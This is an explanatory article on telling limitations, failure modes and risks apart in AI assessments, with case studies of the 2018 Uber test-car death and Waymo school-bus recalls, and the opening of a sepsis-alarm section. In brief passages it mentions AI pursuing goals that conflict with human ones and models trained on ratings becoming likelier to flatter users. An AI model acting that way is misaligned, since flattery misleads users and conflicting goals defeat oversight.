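# Limitations, failure modes and risks: telling them apart when assessing AI systems

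## What the three terms mean and where they come from

People who assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems record three kinds of finding. A limitation is something a model does badly. A failure mode is a way that a product built on the model can go wrong. A risk is a harm that may follow, together with how likely and how severe it would be. Many assessments put all three in one list, usually under the heading "risks", so readers cannot easily tell which entries are test results, which are engineering problems and which are decisions for a manager.

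The three terms are hard to tell apart partly because they have different origins. In 1980, a committee of computer engineers began work on a shared vocabulary for failure. Standards bodies have defined risk separately for product safety and for the management of organisations. "Limitation" has no comparable history, and model developers mostly use it in its everyday sense. No single standard defines all three terms together.

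### A model and the system around it

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text in response to what someone types. The model is only the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Suppose an online furniture shop builds a customer-service assistant on one. The shop writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to a search tool that fetches pages of shop policy, gives it access to order records, adds a chat window and filters its replies. Staff take over when a conversation goes badly. The system is the model together with all of this, as the shop uses it to answer customers. If a publisher built a proofreading tool on the same model, that tool would be a different system.

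Official definitions do not always draw this line. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* for organisations that build or use AI. It defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system whose outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, influence real or virtual environments. This definition fits the shop's assistant, and arguably the bare model too.

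The engineers' definition of a system is more useful here. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues described a system as an entity that interacts across a boundary with other entities, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. Each component is itself a system with its own components, down to the level where the analyst is no longer interested in the internal structure. By this definition, the model is a component of the assistant, and the assistant is a component of the shop. An assessor therefore has to choose a boundary and state it. If the boundary includes the shop's staff, an employee who ignores a complaint is part of the system going wrong, but if it includes only the software, that employee is part of the system's surroundings.

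### The same problem written three times

A limitation is something a model cannot do, or does unreliably, and that a tester can measure without knowing where people will use the model. A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong, described with its trigger and immediate effect.

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, gives settled definitions of harm and hazard. It is published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and is better known as Guide 51. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A risk is a possible harm, judged by how likely it is and how severe it would be in a stated use.

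The furniture shop's assistant can supply an example of all three terms. The details and figures are invented.

| Written as | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Limitation | When the documents it receives do not contain the answer to a question, the model often produces a plausible invented answer. |
| Failure mode | When a customer asks about returning a clearance sofa and the search tool finds no matching policy, the assistant sends an invented return period as the shop's own policy. |
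| Risk | Customers who rely on an invented return period may find too late that they cannot return what they bought. The shop expects about ten such cases a month, at a few hundred pounds each. |

The limitation describes the model, the failure mode describes the assistant, and the risk describes what could happen to customers, so each needs different evidence. A tester can establish the limitation by giving the model a few hundred questions whose answers are missing from the documents, and the result is equally useful to the publisher and the furniture shop. To establish the failure mode, the tester needs the shop's own search tool and policy pages, because a better search might have found the clearance terms. The risk depends on how many customers ask, how many believe the reply, and what a sofa costs.

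The hazard in this case is a false return policy on the screen of someone who may act on it. Writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits and released again as a preprint in June 2026, sets out to correct this. One of its examples of a hazard is a language model whose biased output harms some groups of people and benefits others. Khlaaf turns this into a risk by adding a severity ("critical", because the output may injure several people or cause consequential errors for many) and a likelihood ("occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten). A hazard needs both ratings to be placed on the grid that Khlaaf takes from a US military safety standard. Severity runs from 1 to 4 and frequency from A to E, so this example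 would be a 2C.

### Fault, error and failure

The term "failure mode" builds on an older vocabulary of fault, error and failure, on which authorities disagree. Khlaaf follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary of systems and software engineering, in which error comes first, then fault, then failure. An error is a human action that produces an incorrect result, or an erroneous state of the system. A fault is the manifestation of an error in software. A failure is the system's loss of its ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits, and it can occur when the system encounters a fault.

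Avižienis and colleagues start with the fault, which they define as the judged or supposed cause of an error. An error is the part of a system's total state, visible to its users or not, that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from correct service. For example, a programmer at the furniture shop means to enter a return period of 30 days but types 300.

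| What happens | ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, after Khlaaf | Avižienis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer types the wrong number | Error (a human action) | Mistake, which introduces a fault |
| The wrong number sits unused in the program | Fault | Fault, still dormant |
| A customer's question makes the program load the number | The system encounters the fault; its wrong state is also an error | Error |
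| The customer reads "300 days" | Failure | Failure |

So "we found an error" may mean that somebody made a mistake at the keyboard or that a running program holds a wrong value, depending on whose definition is used. Khlaaf acknowledges that these terms have no consistent meaning across standards. Avižienis and colleagues cared more about the concepts than the labels, and chose words to match phrases engineers already used, such as fault tolerance, error correction and failure rate. In an AI assessment, it is practical to rely mainly on "failure", which comes last in both orders, and to name a source whenever the exact meaning of "fault" or "error" matters.

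There is also a smaller disagreement about what counts as a "failure". Khlaaf follows a definition that measures failure partly against specified limits. Avižienis and colleagues measure it against what the system is for. They allow that a service can match its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault was in the specification. They acknowledge that, on this view, people may dispute whether a failure occurred and may recognise it only by its consequences. This matters for AI because nobody can write a full specification of a good answer to an open question.

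A failure mode, for Avižienis and colleagues, is one of the forms that the departure from correct service can take. They sort failure modes from four viewpoints, and each of them suggests a question to ask about the shop's assistant:

- What is wrong: the content of the reply, its timing, or both? An invented return period is a content failure.
- Does the system signal the failure? The assistant sends the invented period with no warning, so the failure is unsignalled.
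- Do all users see the same thing? Two customers may receive two different invented periods.
- How serious are the consequences for the surroundings?

The closest of these terms to a limitation is the dormant fault, a defect that does nothing until some input activates it. The match is imperfect because a fault is the cause of an error in a particular system, whereas a model that multiplies badly has that weakness whether or not anyone asks it to multiply. Nobody would call the weakness a fault in a tool that writes birthday verses. A machine-learning model also contains nothing that corresponds to the mistyped 300 because, as Khlaaf observes, its design determines how it learns, not what it learns.

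### Three definitions of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general guideline on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Kovalevsky (2023) reproduces this definition in a glossary in *Understanding ISO 31000*. The companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, repeats it and adds notes that define an effect as a deviation from the expected, which can be positive, negative or both. India adopted ISO 31073 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022).

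ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk more narrowly, as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...". The EU AI Act uses almost the same definition. Guide 51 divides the probability into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has happened.

NIST's definition of risk falls between those of ISO 31000 and Guide 51. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI framework that the institute is now revising, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Those consequences may be good or bad, an idea adapted from ISO 31000. For bad outcomes, the chapter narrows the definition to the size and likelihood of the harm, which is close to Guide 51. However, it includes a much wider range of those who can be harmed, covering individuals,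 groups, communities, organisations, society and the planet.

The three definitions apply differently to the furniture shop. Under ISO 31000, the possibility that the assistant will handle twice as many questions as planned is a risk, because it is an uncertain effect on an objective. NIST would record it as an opportunity, and Guide 51 does not cover it. If a customer loses £300 on a sofa, NIST would count the loss as harm, but it is doubtful that Guide 51 would, since the customer is not injured and the sofa is undamaged. All three definitions apply if the assistant gives wrong instructions for fixing a bookcase to a wall and the bookcase falls on a child.

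The most workable test for sorting the contents of an AI assessment is the probability and severity of harm, with harm defined as broadly as NIST defines it. The ISO 31000 definition suits a board of directors weighing gains against losses, but nearly any uncertain fact about a model could count as a risk under it. The confusion is not limited to AI or to English. The entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, notes that the French word *risque* also denotes the source of harm, which English calls a "hazard".

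### Who owns a risk

ISO's vocabulary, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, defines a risk owner as a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. Both are required, so an engineer who gets the blame but cannot delay a launch is not the risk owner, and neither is a director who could delay it but is not accountable for the result.

ISO's definition of risk does not require an owner. The vocabulary defines risk among its basic terms and risk owner much later, among the terms for the management process. A danger to customers is a risk even if nobody at the shop has taken charge of it, though in that case the risk is not being managed. People who say that an item without an owner "is not a risk" confuse risk with risk management, which gives an organisation an excuse not to name an owner.

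*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the methods of safety engineering to the most capable AI models. In its account, developers first try to eliminate a hazard, and where they cannot, they reduce its likelihood or severity. The risk that remains is the residual risk, and its owner decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Under British safety regulation, risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training models on human ratings, which makes some harmful output less likely but can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, a risk that an owner might knowingly accept.

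The owner of an AI risk is often hard to identify, because one company trains the model and another puts it to use. NIST warns that those who deploy a pre-trained model may not recognise that their use carries risks its developer did not anticipate, and that developers often do not know how others will use what they release. NIST says they all share responsibility. That is fair in principle, but it does not settle whose budget should pay for a better search tool for the furniture shop.

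### From limitation to harm

The terms form a causal chain. It begins with a limitation, which has no effect until a circumstance in use turns it into harmful behaviour. That circumstance is called a triggering condition, a term also used in the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. At the furniture shop, the limitation is the model's tendency to invent answers, and the trigger is a question about a sofa whose return terms the search tool cannot find. The model then produces a false return period. This is a failure of the model but not yet of the assistant, because, as Avižienis and colleagues put it, the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it.

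Safeguards come next. These are any measures that make a failure less likely or its consequences less severe. The shop's filter might compare every stated return period with a list of real ones and hold back any reply that does not match. Luck can also prevent a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that systems contain unplanned redundancy, and that the program may overwrite a wrong value before anything uses it. Planned safeguards do not always have their intended effect, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes. If nothing stops the false reply, the customer receives it and the system has failed.

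There may still be no harm, because the customer may keep the sofa, check the printed terms, or ring the shop and reach an employee who honours the promise. Since each step leading to harm happens only some of the time, the risk can be small even when a model's error rate is high, and large even when errors are rare.

Khlaaf's table of hazards has a similar structure, with separate columns for the source of each hazard, the event that triggers it and its possible effect. One row covers a program that classifies photographs of skin for signs of cancer. The model has a limitation because its training data did not properly represent some groups of people. The trigger is the use of the program on skin that is not white, and the effect is a greater chance that it will miss a cancer or label it benign. Khlaaf rates this risk 2B, critical and probable, in the accompanying template.

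In the next row, an ordinary programming defect causes the failure, and a better-trained model would not have prevented it. A calculation in a self-driving car has too little numerical precision and yields "not a number", the marker that computers use for an undefined result. This value takes the place of the speed limit in the car's planning software, and the car accelerates out of control. Another row concerns a worker who labels training data and has to read material that promotes hate crimes against people of the worker's own gender identity. This can cause lasting mental illness, even when everything runs as planned.

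The links are also many-to-many. One limitation can lead to many failure modes. The model that invents return periods, for example, may also invent delivery dates and guarantees. One failure mode can also have several causes. Suppose an administrator connects the search tool to last year's policy pages, and the model accurately reproduces the old return period. The customer sees the same failure as before, a wrong period stated as policy, but the cause is now what Avižienis and colleagues call a configuration fault, and retraining the model would not fix it. Avižienis and colleagues add that investigators of a system failure often find several faults present at once. ISO's vocabulary, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, likewise allows an event to have several causes and several consequences. A table that pairs each limitation with exactly one failure and one risk is therefore almost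 certainly incomplete.

### One list for everything

The largest published collection of AI risks mixes the three terms. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) copies entries from published classifications of AI risk into a single database and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The database began with about 770 entries from 43 frameworks and has since grown to more than 1,700 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The seventh domain is called "AI system safety, failures & limitations", and in a version with 1,612 entries it was the largest, with 26% of them.

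Its six subdomains cover different kinds of things. "Lack of capability or robustness", the most common subdomain in the whole database at 9%, mostly concerns limitations. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" concerns things a model does well. Lack of transparency describes how little people understand of a model's workings, and multi-agent risks arise from the way several AI systems interact. The remaining two are AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and the welfare of AI systems themselves. Even a single risk entry can include a limitation, a failure and a harm. Slattery and colleagues describe lack of capability as unreliable performance that exposes systems to errors and failures, which can have significant consequences.

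The mixture comes from the literature, because Slattery and colleagues had a rule of recording each risk as its original authors had presented it, without interpretation. They also defined AI risk broadly, as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with the development or deployment of AI, which requires neither a likelihood nor a severity. One framework they drew on, by Tianyu Cui and colleagues, lists twelve risks, according to the summary in MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024). The twelve include hallucinations (a model's false or nonsensical output), untrustworthy external tools and improper uses with adverse social effects. By the definitions above, these are respectively a limitation, a weakness of the system and something close to a harm. Cui and colleagues also sort the risks by the part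 of the system concerned (input, model, toolchain or output), so a reader can see where a remedy might work. This sorting keeps much of the distinction between model and system, though under different names.

There is still a good case for such catalogues. None of the source documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered all 24 subdomains, and the average was eight, so a team that starts from any one published list will probably miss most of them. In a press release quoted in FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance*, Peter Slattery worries that decision-makers may consult incomplete overviews and "develop collective blind spots". Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) also explain in *The AI risk repository* that people may use the same word for different problems, or different words for the same problem. Strictly sorting entries before adding them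 would have made the database smaller and tidier, but might have excluded problems that nobody yet knows how to classify. Some practitioners find it useful as it stands. In a testimonial on the project's website, the head of AI at Credo AI, a company that sells governance software, credits the MIT AI Risk Repository with providing a structured starting point for the firm's own classification, though this is not a test of the catalogue.

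Khlaaf had already objected that attempts to collect every possible harm from machine-learning models do not show how a harm applies to a particular system, how likely it is, or how to find it. The objection is sound, but it applies more to how people use a catalogue than to whether they should have one. The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, shows one way to use a broad scheme without relying on it alone. It sorts incidents by the MIT domains, with 261 listed under safety, failures and limitations. It also has a separate scheme with fields for the AI's goal, technology and technical failure, so a reader can look up what broke without first deciding what kind of risk it was.

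ISO's vocabulary, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, divides risk assessment into identifying risks, analysing them to determine their level, and evaluating whether that level is acceptable. This suggests that a catalogue belongs in the first step. A long, untidy list helps identify risks, but it cannot determine their level, because the furniture shop and the publisher could both tick "hallucinations" and face quite different losses.

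## The 2018 Uber test-car death: harm from a system that worked as designed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that the Advanced Technologies Group of Uber, the ride-hailing company, had fitted with an experimental driving system and was testing on public streets. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so the crash is a real case of the chain from limitation to harm in which nothing in the car had broken.

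### The last six seconds

Uber's system used radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where the object would go. The prediction depended partly on the object's tracking history (its recorded earlier positions) and partly on a goal that came with its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane.

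Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded this history and treated the object as new. The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it assumed that they would stay where they were. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could work out that they were crossing if it continuously classified them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one.

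| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
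| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; collision imminent |

The woman was crossing the road throughout, but each time the software reclassified her, it lost the evidence that she was moving. The car was travelling at about 44 mph. Shortly before the crash it slowed slightly, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the delay to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The operator received no alert when the delay began. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision when the delay ended, the car would brake up to the limit; otherwise, it would sound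 an alarm and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The car was already too close to stop when the one-second delay, the most striking part of this design, began. At 43 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 2.8 seconds to stop, and this one had 1.2. Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, so reaching full permitted braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. Braking immediately within those limits would have only somewhat reduced the speed at which the car hit the woman, which was 39 mph.

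The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking switched on. The braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact, about when Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so these figures are probably optimistic. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting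 it.

The only remaining safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television programme. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, which would probably have been enough to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

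### Sorting the elements

| Element | Category |
|---|---|
| The system cannot settle on a class for a person walking with a bicycle. | Limitation |
| When a person crosses away from a crosswalk and the class keeps changing, the car predicts the wrong path and does not slow down. | Failure mode |
| When a collision is imminent and permitted braking cannot prevent it, the car waits for a second and then slows gently. | Failure mode |
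| The Volvo's emergency braking is off. | Missing safeguard, which raises the risk |
| The operator watches a phone instead of the road. | Failure mode of a safeguard |
| A test car may kill a pedestrian at up to 45 mph on a city route that the fleet has driven about 50,000 times. | Risk |

Testers could measure the unstable classification on recorded street scenes without knowing which city the car would drive in. Engineers wrote the rule that discarded the tracking history into the software around the classifier, and they could change that rule without improving the classifier. A system that kept the woman's earlier positions could have predicted her path even while it misclassified her as a bicycle.

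The gentle slowing is harder to classify. Uber intended it, so anyone who measures failure against a written specification would say that the car did not fail. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what a system is for, so on their view the car did fail, and the fault was in the specification. The second view is more useful here because it treats the rule as something to repair.

The NTSB similarly distinguished limitations from risk. It accepted that an experimental system will have limitations and found that how much they endanger people depends on redundancies and other safety measures. The evidence from Tempe supports this, because even with the same unstable classifier, the woman would probably have lived if the operator had been watching or the Volvo's automatic braking had been on. Uber could not have learned how dangerous its tests were from a score for the classifier alone,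 however accurate the score.

Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing between crosswalks, and their training included motorised dummies that simulated such people. Uber had therefore trained its operators for a situation that its software did not handle, but it had no adequate process for assessing what would happen if an operator missed a pedestrian. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

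In autumn 2017, Uber also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In those they did review between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against phones.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The agency does not assign blame, and the order of these findings matters less than it may seem. Its review of the research found that people are consistently poor at monitoring automation and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. A company that relies on a human monitor should therefore expect this safeguard to weaken as its software improves.

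### Harm without malfunction

The fault-free test is whether the harm could occur with every part working as specified. If it could, checking for broken parts will not remove the risk. Road-vehicle engineers have one standard for harm that requires a fault and another for harm that can occur without one.

ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers random hardware failures, such as a sensor that stops working, and systematic failures, such as a programming defect. It assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 addresses the danger that a function can pose even when it works as intended. Its final text, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers, so a vehicle maker needs both standards.

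ISO published this text four years after the crash, and it applies to production vehicles, so Uber did not violate it. Its vocabulary nevertheless fits the case well. The umbrella term is functional insufficiency, which covers two kinds of weakness. An insufficiency of specification, according to the draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), is a specification, possibly incomplete, that leads to hazardous behaviour in combination with one or more triggering conditions. Uber's software had several:

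- It gave pedestrians no goal of crossing between crosswalks.
- It discarded an object's earlier positions when the class changed.
- It did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

A performance insufficiency is a limit in what the technology can do that contributes to hazardous behaviour. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, because Uber wanted the system to classify objects correctly and it did not. The triggering condition, the circumstance that set off the hazardous behaviour, was a person walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

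ISO's draft called the performance shortfall a "performance limitation". The final text changed the wording, which helps because functional insufficiencies lead to hazardous behaviour by definition, while a limitation may be harmless. This one would be harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs. The draft used "potential functional insufficiency" only when nobody had yet established a link to hazardous behaviour.

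ISO conceded in the draft that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but said that they need different measures. Testing the Tempe car's software against its specification, for example, would confirm that it discards tracking history when an object's classification changes, and the software would pass. Finding the problem requires questioning the specification, which could be done by putting a person with a bicycle in front of the car. Khlaaf makes the same point about AI in general, that safety work has to consider the harm a system can do while meeting its specification.

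The result of the fault-free test also depends on whether the assessor counts the operator as part of the system. Every part of the car and its software did what Uber had designed it to do, apart from the classifier, whose errors Uber expected at this stage. But the operator broke Uber's rules by not watching the road, so a system that includes the operator did not work as specified. An assessor who considers only this wider system may attribute the death to one employee's misconduct and leave the software unchanged.

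ISO 21448 also covers operator misuse that a designer could reasonably foresee, and the draft includes inattention by the driver of a partly automated car as an example. It excludes deliberate abuse, such as attaching a false hand to the steering wheel to fool a sensor. Watching television at the wheel was deliberate and against company rules, so one could argue that it was abuse. However, Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones, which makes it hard to call this unforeseeable. In the draft's terms, it was indirect misuse, because it kept the operator from controlling the car's dangerous behaviour but did not cause that behaviour.

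### Design responses, and what Uber changed

ISO groups measures against functional insufficiencies under four headings: modifying the system, restricting the function, handing over authority, and addressing foreseeable misuse. Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. By the time it resumed them in December 2018, it had made changes of all four kinds.

| Response | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
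|---|---|---|
| Modify the system | Earlier positions lost when the class changed; one-second delay; Volvo braking off | Earlier positions kept; people may cross anywhere; immediate braking, even if only to soften a crash; Volvo braking on |
| Restrict the function | Up to 45 mph on mapped routes in several cities | Up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |
| Hand over authority | One operator, who also recorded unusual events on a tablet | Two operators, with the one in the driver's seat free to watch the road |
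| Address foreseeable misuse | Camera recordings that supervisors rarely reviewed | A chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to a supervisor |

Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking early enough to avoid her. Uber was testing its own repair on a case it already knew, so the result is little evidence of how the car would handle another unusual pedestrian.

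Removing the one-second delay may also have worked only because Uber restricted the car's speed. Uber had introduced the delay to prevent false alarms and reported no increase in them after removing it, but it had observed this only at speeds of up to 25 mph. No one had tested whether the car could do without the delay at 45 mph, when it has to react to objects much further away.

Before the crash, handing control to the operator had been the weakest of the four responses, because a handover is a safeguard only if the person taking over has enough warning and time to act. The system, as designed, handed over control without alerting the operator, 1.2 seconds before impact. To prevent the crash, even an attentive operator would have had to notice the woman unaided, well before the software recognised an emergency.

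Some of Uber's changes concern the company rather than the car, so they fall outside the four headings. Uber created a safety department separate from the engineers who developed and tested the system, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing. The NTSB thought that these changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. That seems right, because the earlier design decisions each had a technical or operational reason, but nobody had the job of considering their combined effect.

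### The operational design domain

Restricting a function requires a description of the conditions in which it is supposed to work, which vehicle engineers call the operational design domain. Under US federal guidance from 2016, this should include the roads, geographic area, range of speeds and environmental conditions. Uber's domain in Tempe consisted of mapped urban and rural roads, excluding highways, at up to 45 mph, in any light and most weather. The software would not engage away from the mapped routes, while the operators were responsible for the weather limits.

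The crash happened inside the car's operational design domain, on a dry, lit, mapped road. The domain described the roads and the weather but not how people behave on those roads. Uber could hardly have excluded people who cross between crosswalks, since they are part of any city street. It could only have chosen quieter roads or lower speeds until the software could handle such crossings. An operational design domain protects people only if the system can handle the triggering conditions inside it.

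Khlaaf proposes that developers and auditors write such domains for AI systems in general. The suggested scheme has five categories:

- the application, such as health, law or finance
- the people involved, from end users to those whose data trained the model
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which a harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race
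- assets, such as data, computing power and money

An assessor would go through every category when looking for hazards, including those that at first seem irrelevant.

A general-purpose model has no natural domain, because the same model may draft contracts, tutor children and answer questions about sofas. Khlaaf argues that such a model has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risk as a whole, and recommends assessing each intended use separately. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and don't approve a generic vehicle.

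This approach suits a company that has already chosen a use for the model. The furniture shop, for instance, could define its domain as questions about orders and returns for which the search tool finds a current policy page. The question about the clearance sofa would then fall outside the domain, and the assistant could pass it to staff. The approach suits the model's developer less well, because the developer must decide whether to release the model before most of its uses exist.

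A domain is also harder to enforce for language than for roads. Uber's software could compare the car's position with a map, but customers can type anything, and no equivalent map separates questions about returns from questions about consumer law. Khlaaf's categories do not solve this problem, because protected characteristics and assets describe who or what might be harmed, not the conditions under which the system should stop. The categories are therefore more useful as a checklist for finding hazards than for setting the domain's boundary.

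### Waymo and stopped school buses

Uber's test car had a person at the wheel, whereas Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet, carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In the autumn of 2025, some of its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on before the buses had finished loading or unloading. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. It explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator.

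Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With it, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road. The sensors were working fully, and there were no collisions.

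By Waymo's account, the harm could have occurred with every part working as specified. The cars were following a rule about courtesy to buses when a rule about children's safety should have come first. This is an insufficiency of specification, and Waymo responded by changing the order of priority. The recall form has only one heading for all such problems, "defect or noncompliance", so a reader has to work out from the description whether something broke.

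The failure mode is that a car that has stopped for a school bus drives on while the bus is still signalling. The risk is that it could hit a child who is crossing. The limitation is less clear. The new method sometimes wrongly predicted that the car was an obstruction, but Waymo's filing gives no error rate. Outsiders can tell the three apart in this case, but they have to rely on Waymo for information about the model.

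The likelihood is also hard to estimate from outside. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district in Texas counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, although it did not finish installing the fix until 17 November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin count had reached 23 by January, and that Waymo said its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week across the country. These figures can't be combined into a rate because the violations were counted in one city and the encounters nationally.

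Unlike Uber in 2018, Waymo had named bodies to make such decisions. Its Field Safety Committee ordered the software fix, and its Safety Board decided on the recall after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. This did not settle who should bear the remaining risk, because the company had the authority to accept a risk whose harm would fall on children at bus stops. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it declined because it considered its software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

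An incident after the fix had a different cause. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A bystander would see the same failure as before, but this time the car relied on a person's wrong answer, so a better order of priorities in the software would not have prevented it. ISO 21448 covers such remote assistance when it can create a safety hazard.

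Waymo has been readier to restrict its cars in other cases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records that, after problems with flooded roads, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars were approved to operate while it worked on a permanent remedy. It also restricted freeway driving in April 2026, after cars in Phoenix had driven past signs closing the ramps to construction zones. It relied on operational changes to prevent a repeat, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and then changed the software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company gives two causes, which could occur separately or together: the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, and they did not recognise the construction zone. The first is an insufficiency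 of specification and the second an insufficiency of performance. They need different repairs, and Waymo's update included both.

The school-bus case is still open. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the 2025 remedy had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This suggests that the failure has become rarer, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

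## A hospital sepsis alarm: the same model, different failures and risks

The Epic Sepsis Model is meant to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and early treatment saves lives. Unlike a self-driving car, which acts on its own predictions, the model only produces a number, which affects the patient only if a nurse or doctor responds to it. Hundreds of hospitals have used the model with different patients, alert settings and staff, which makes it easier to see which problems come from the model and which come from where and how it is used.

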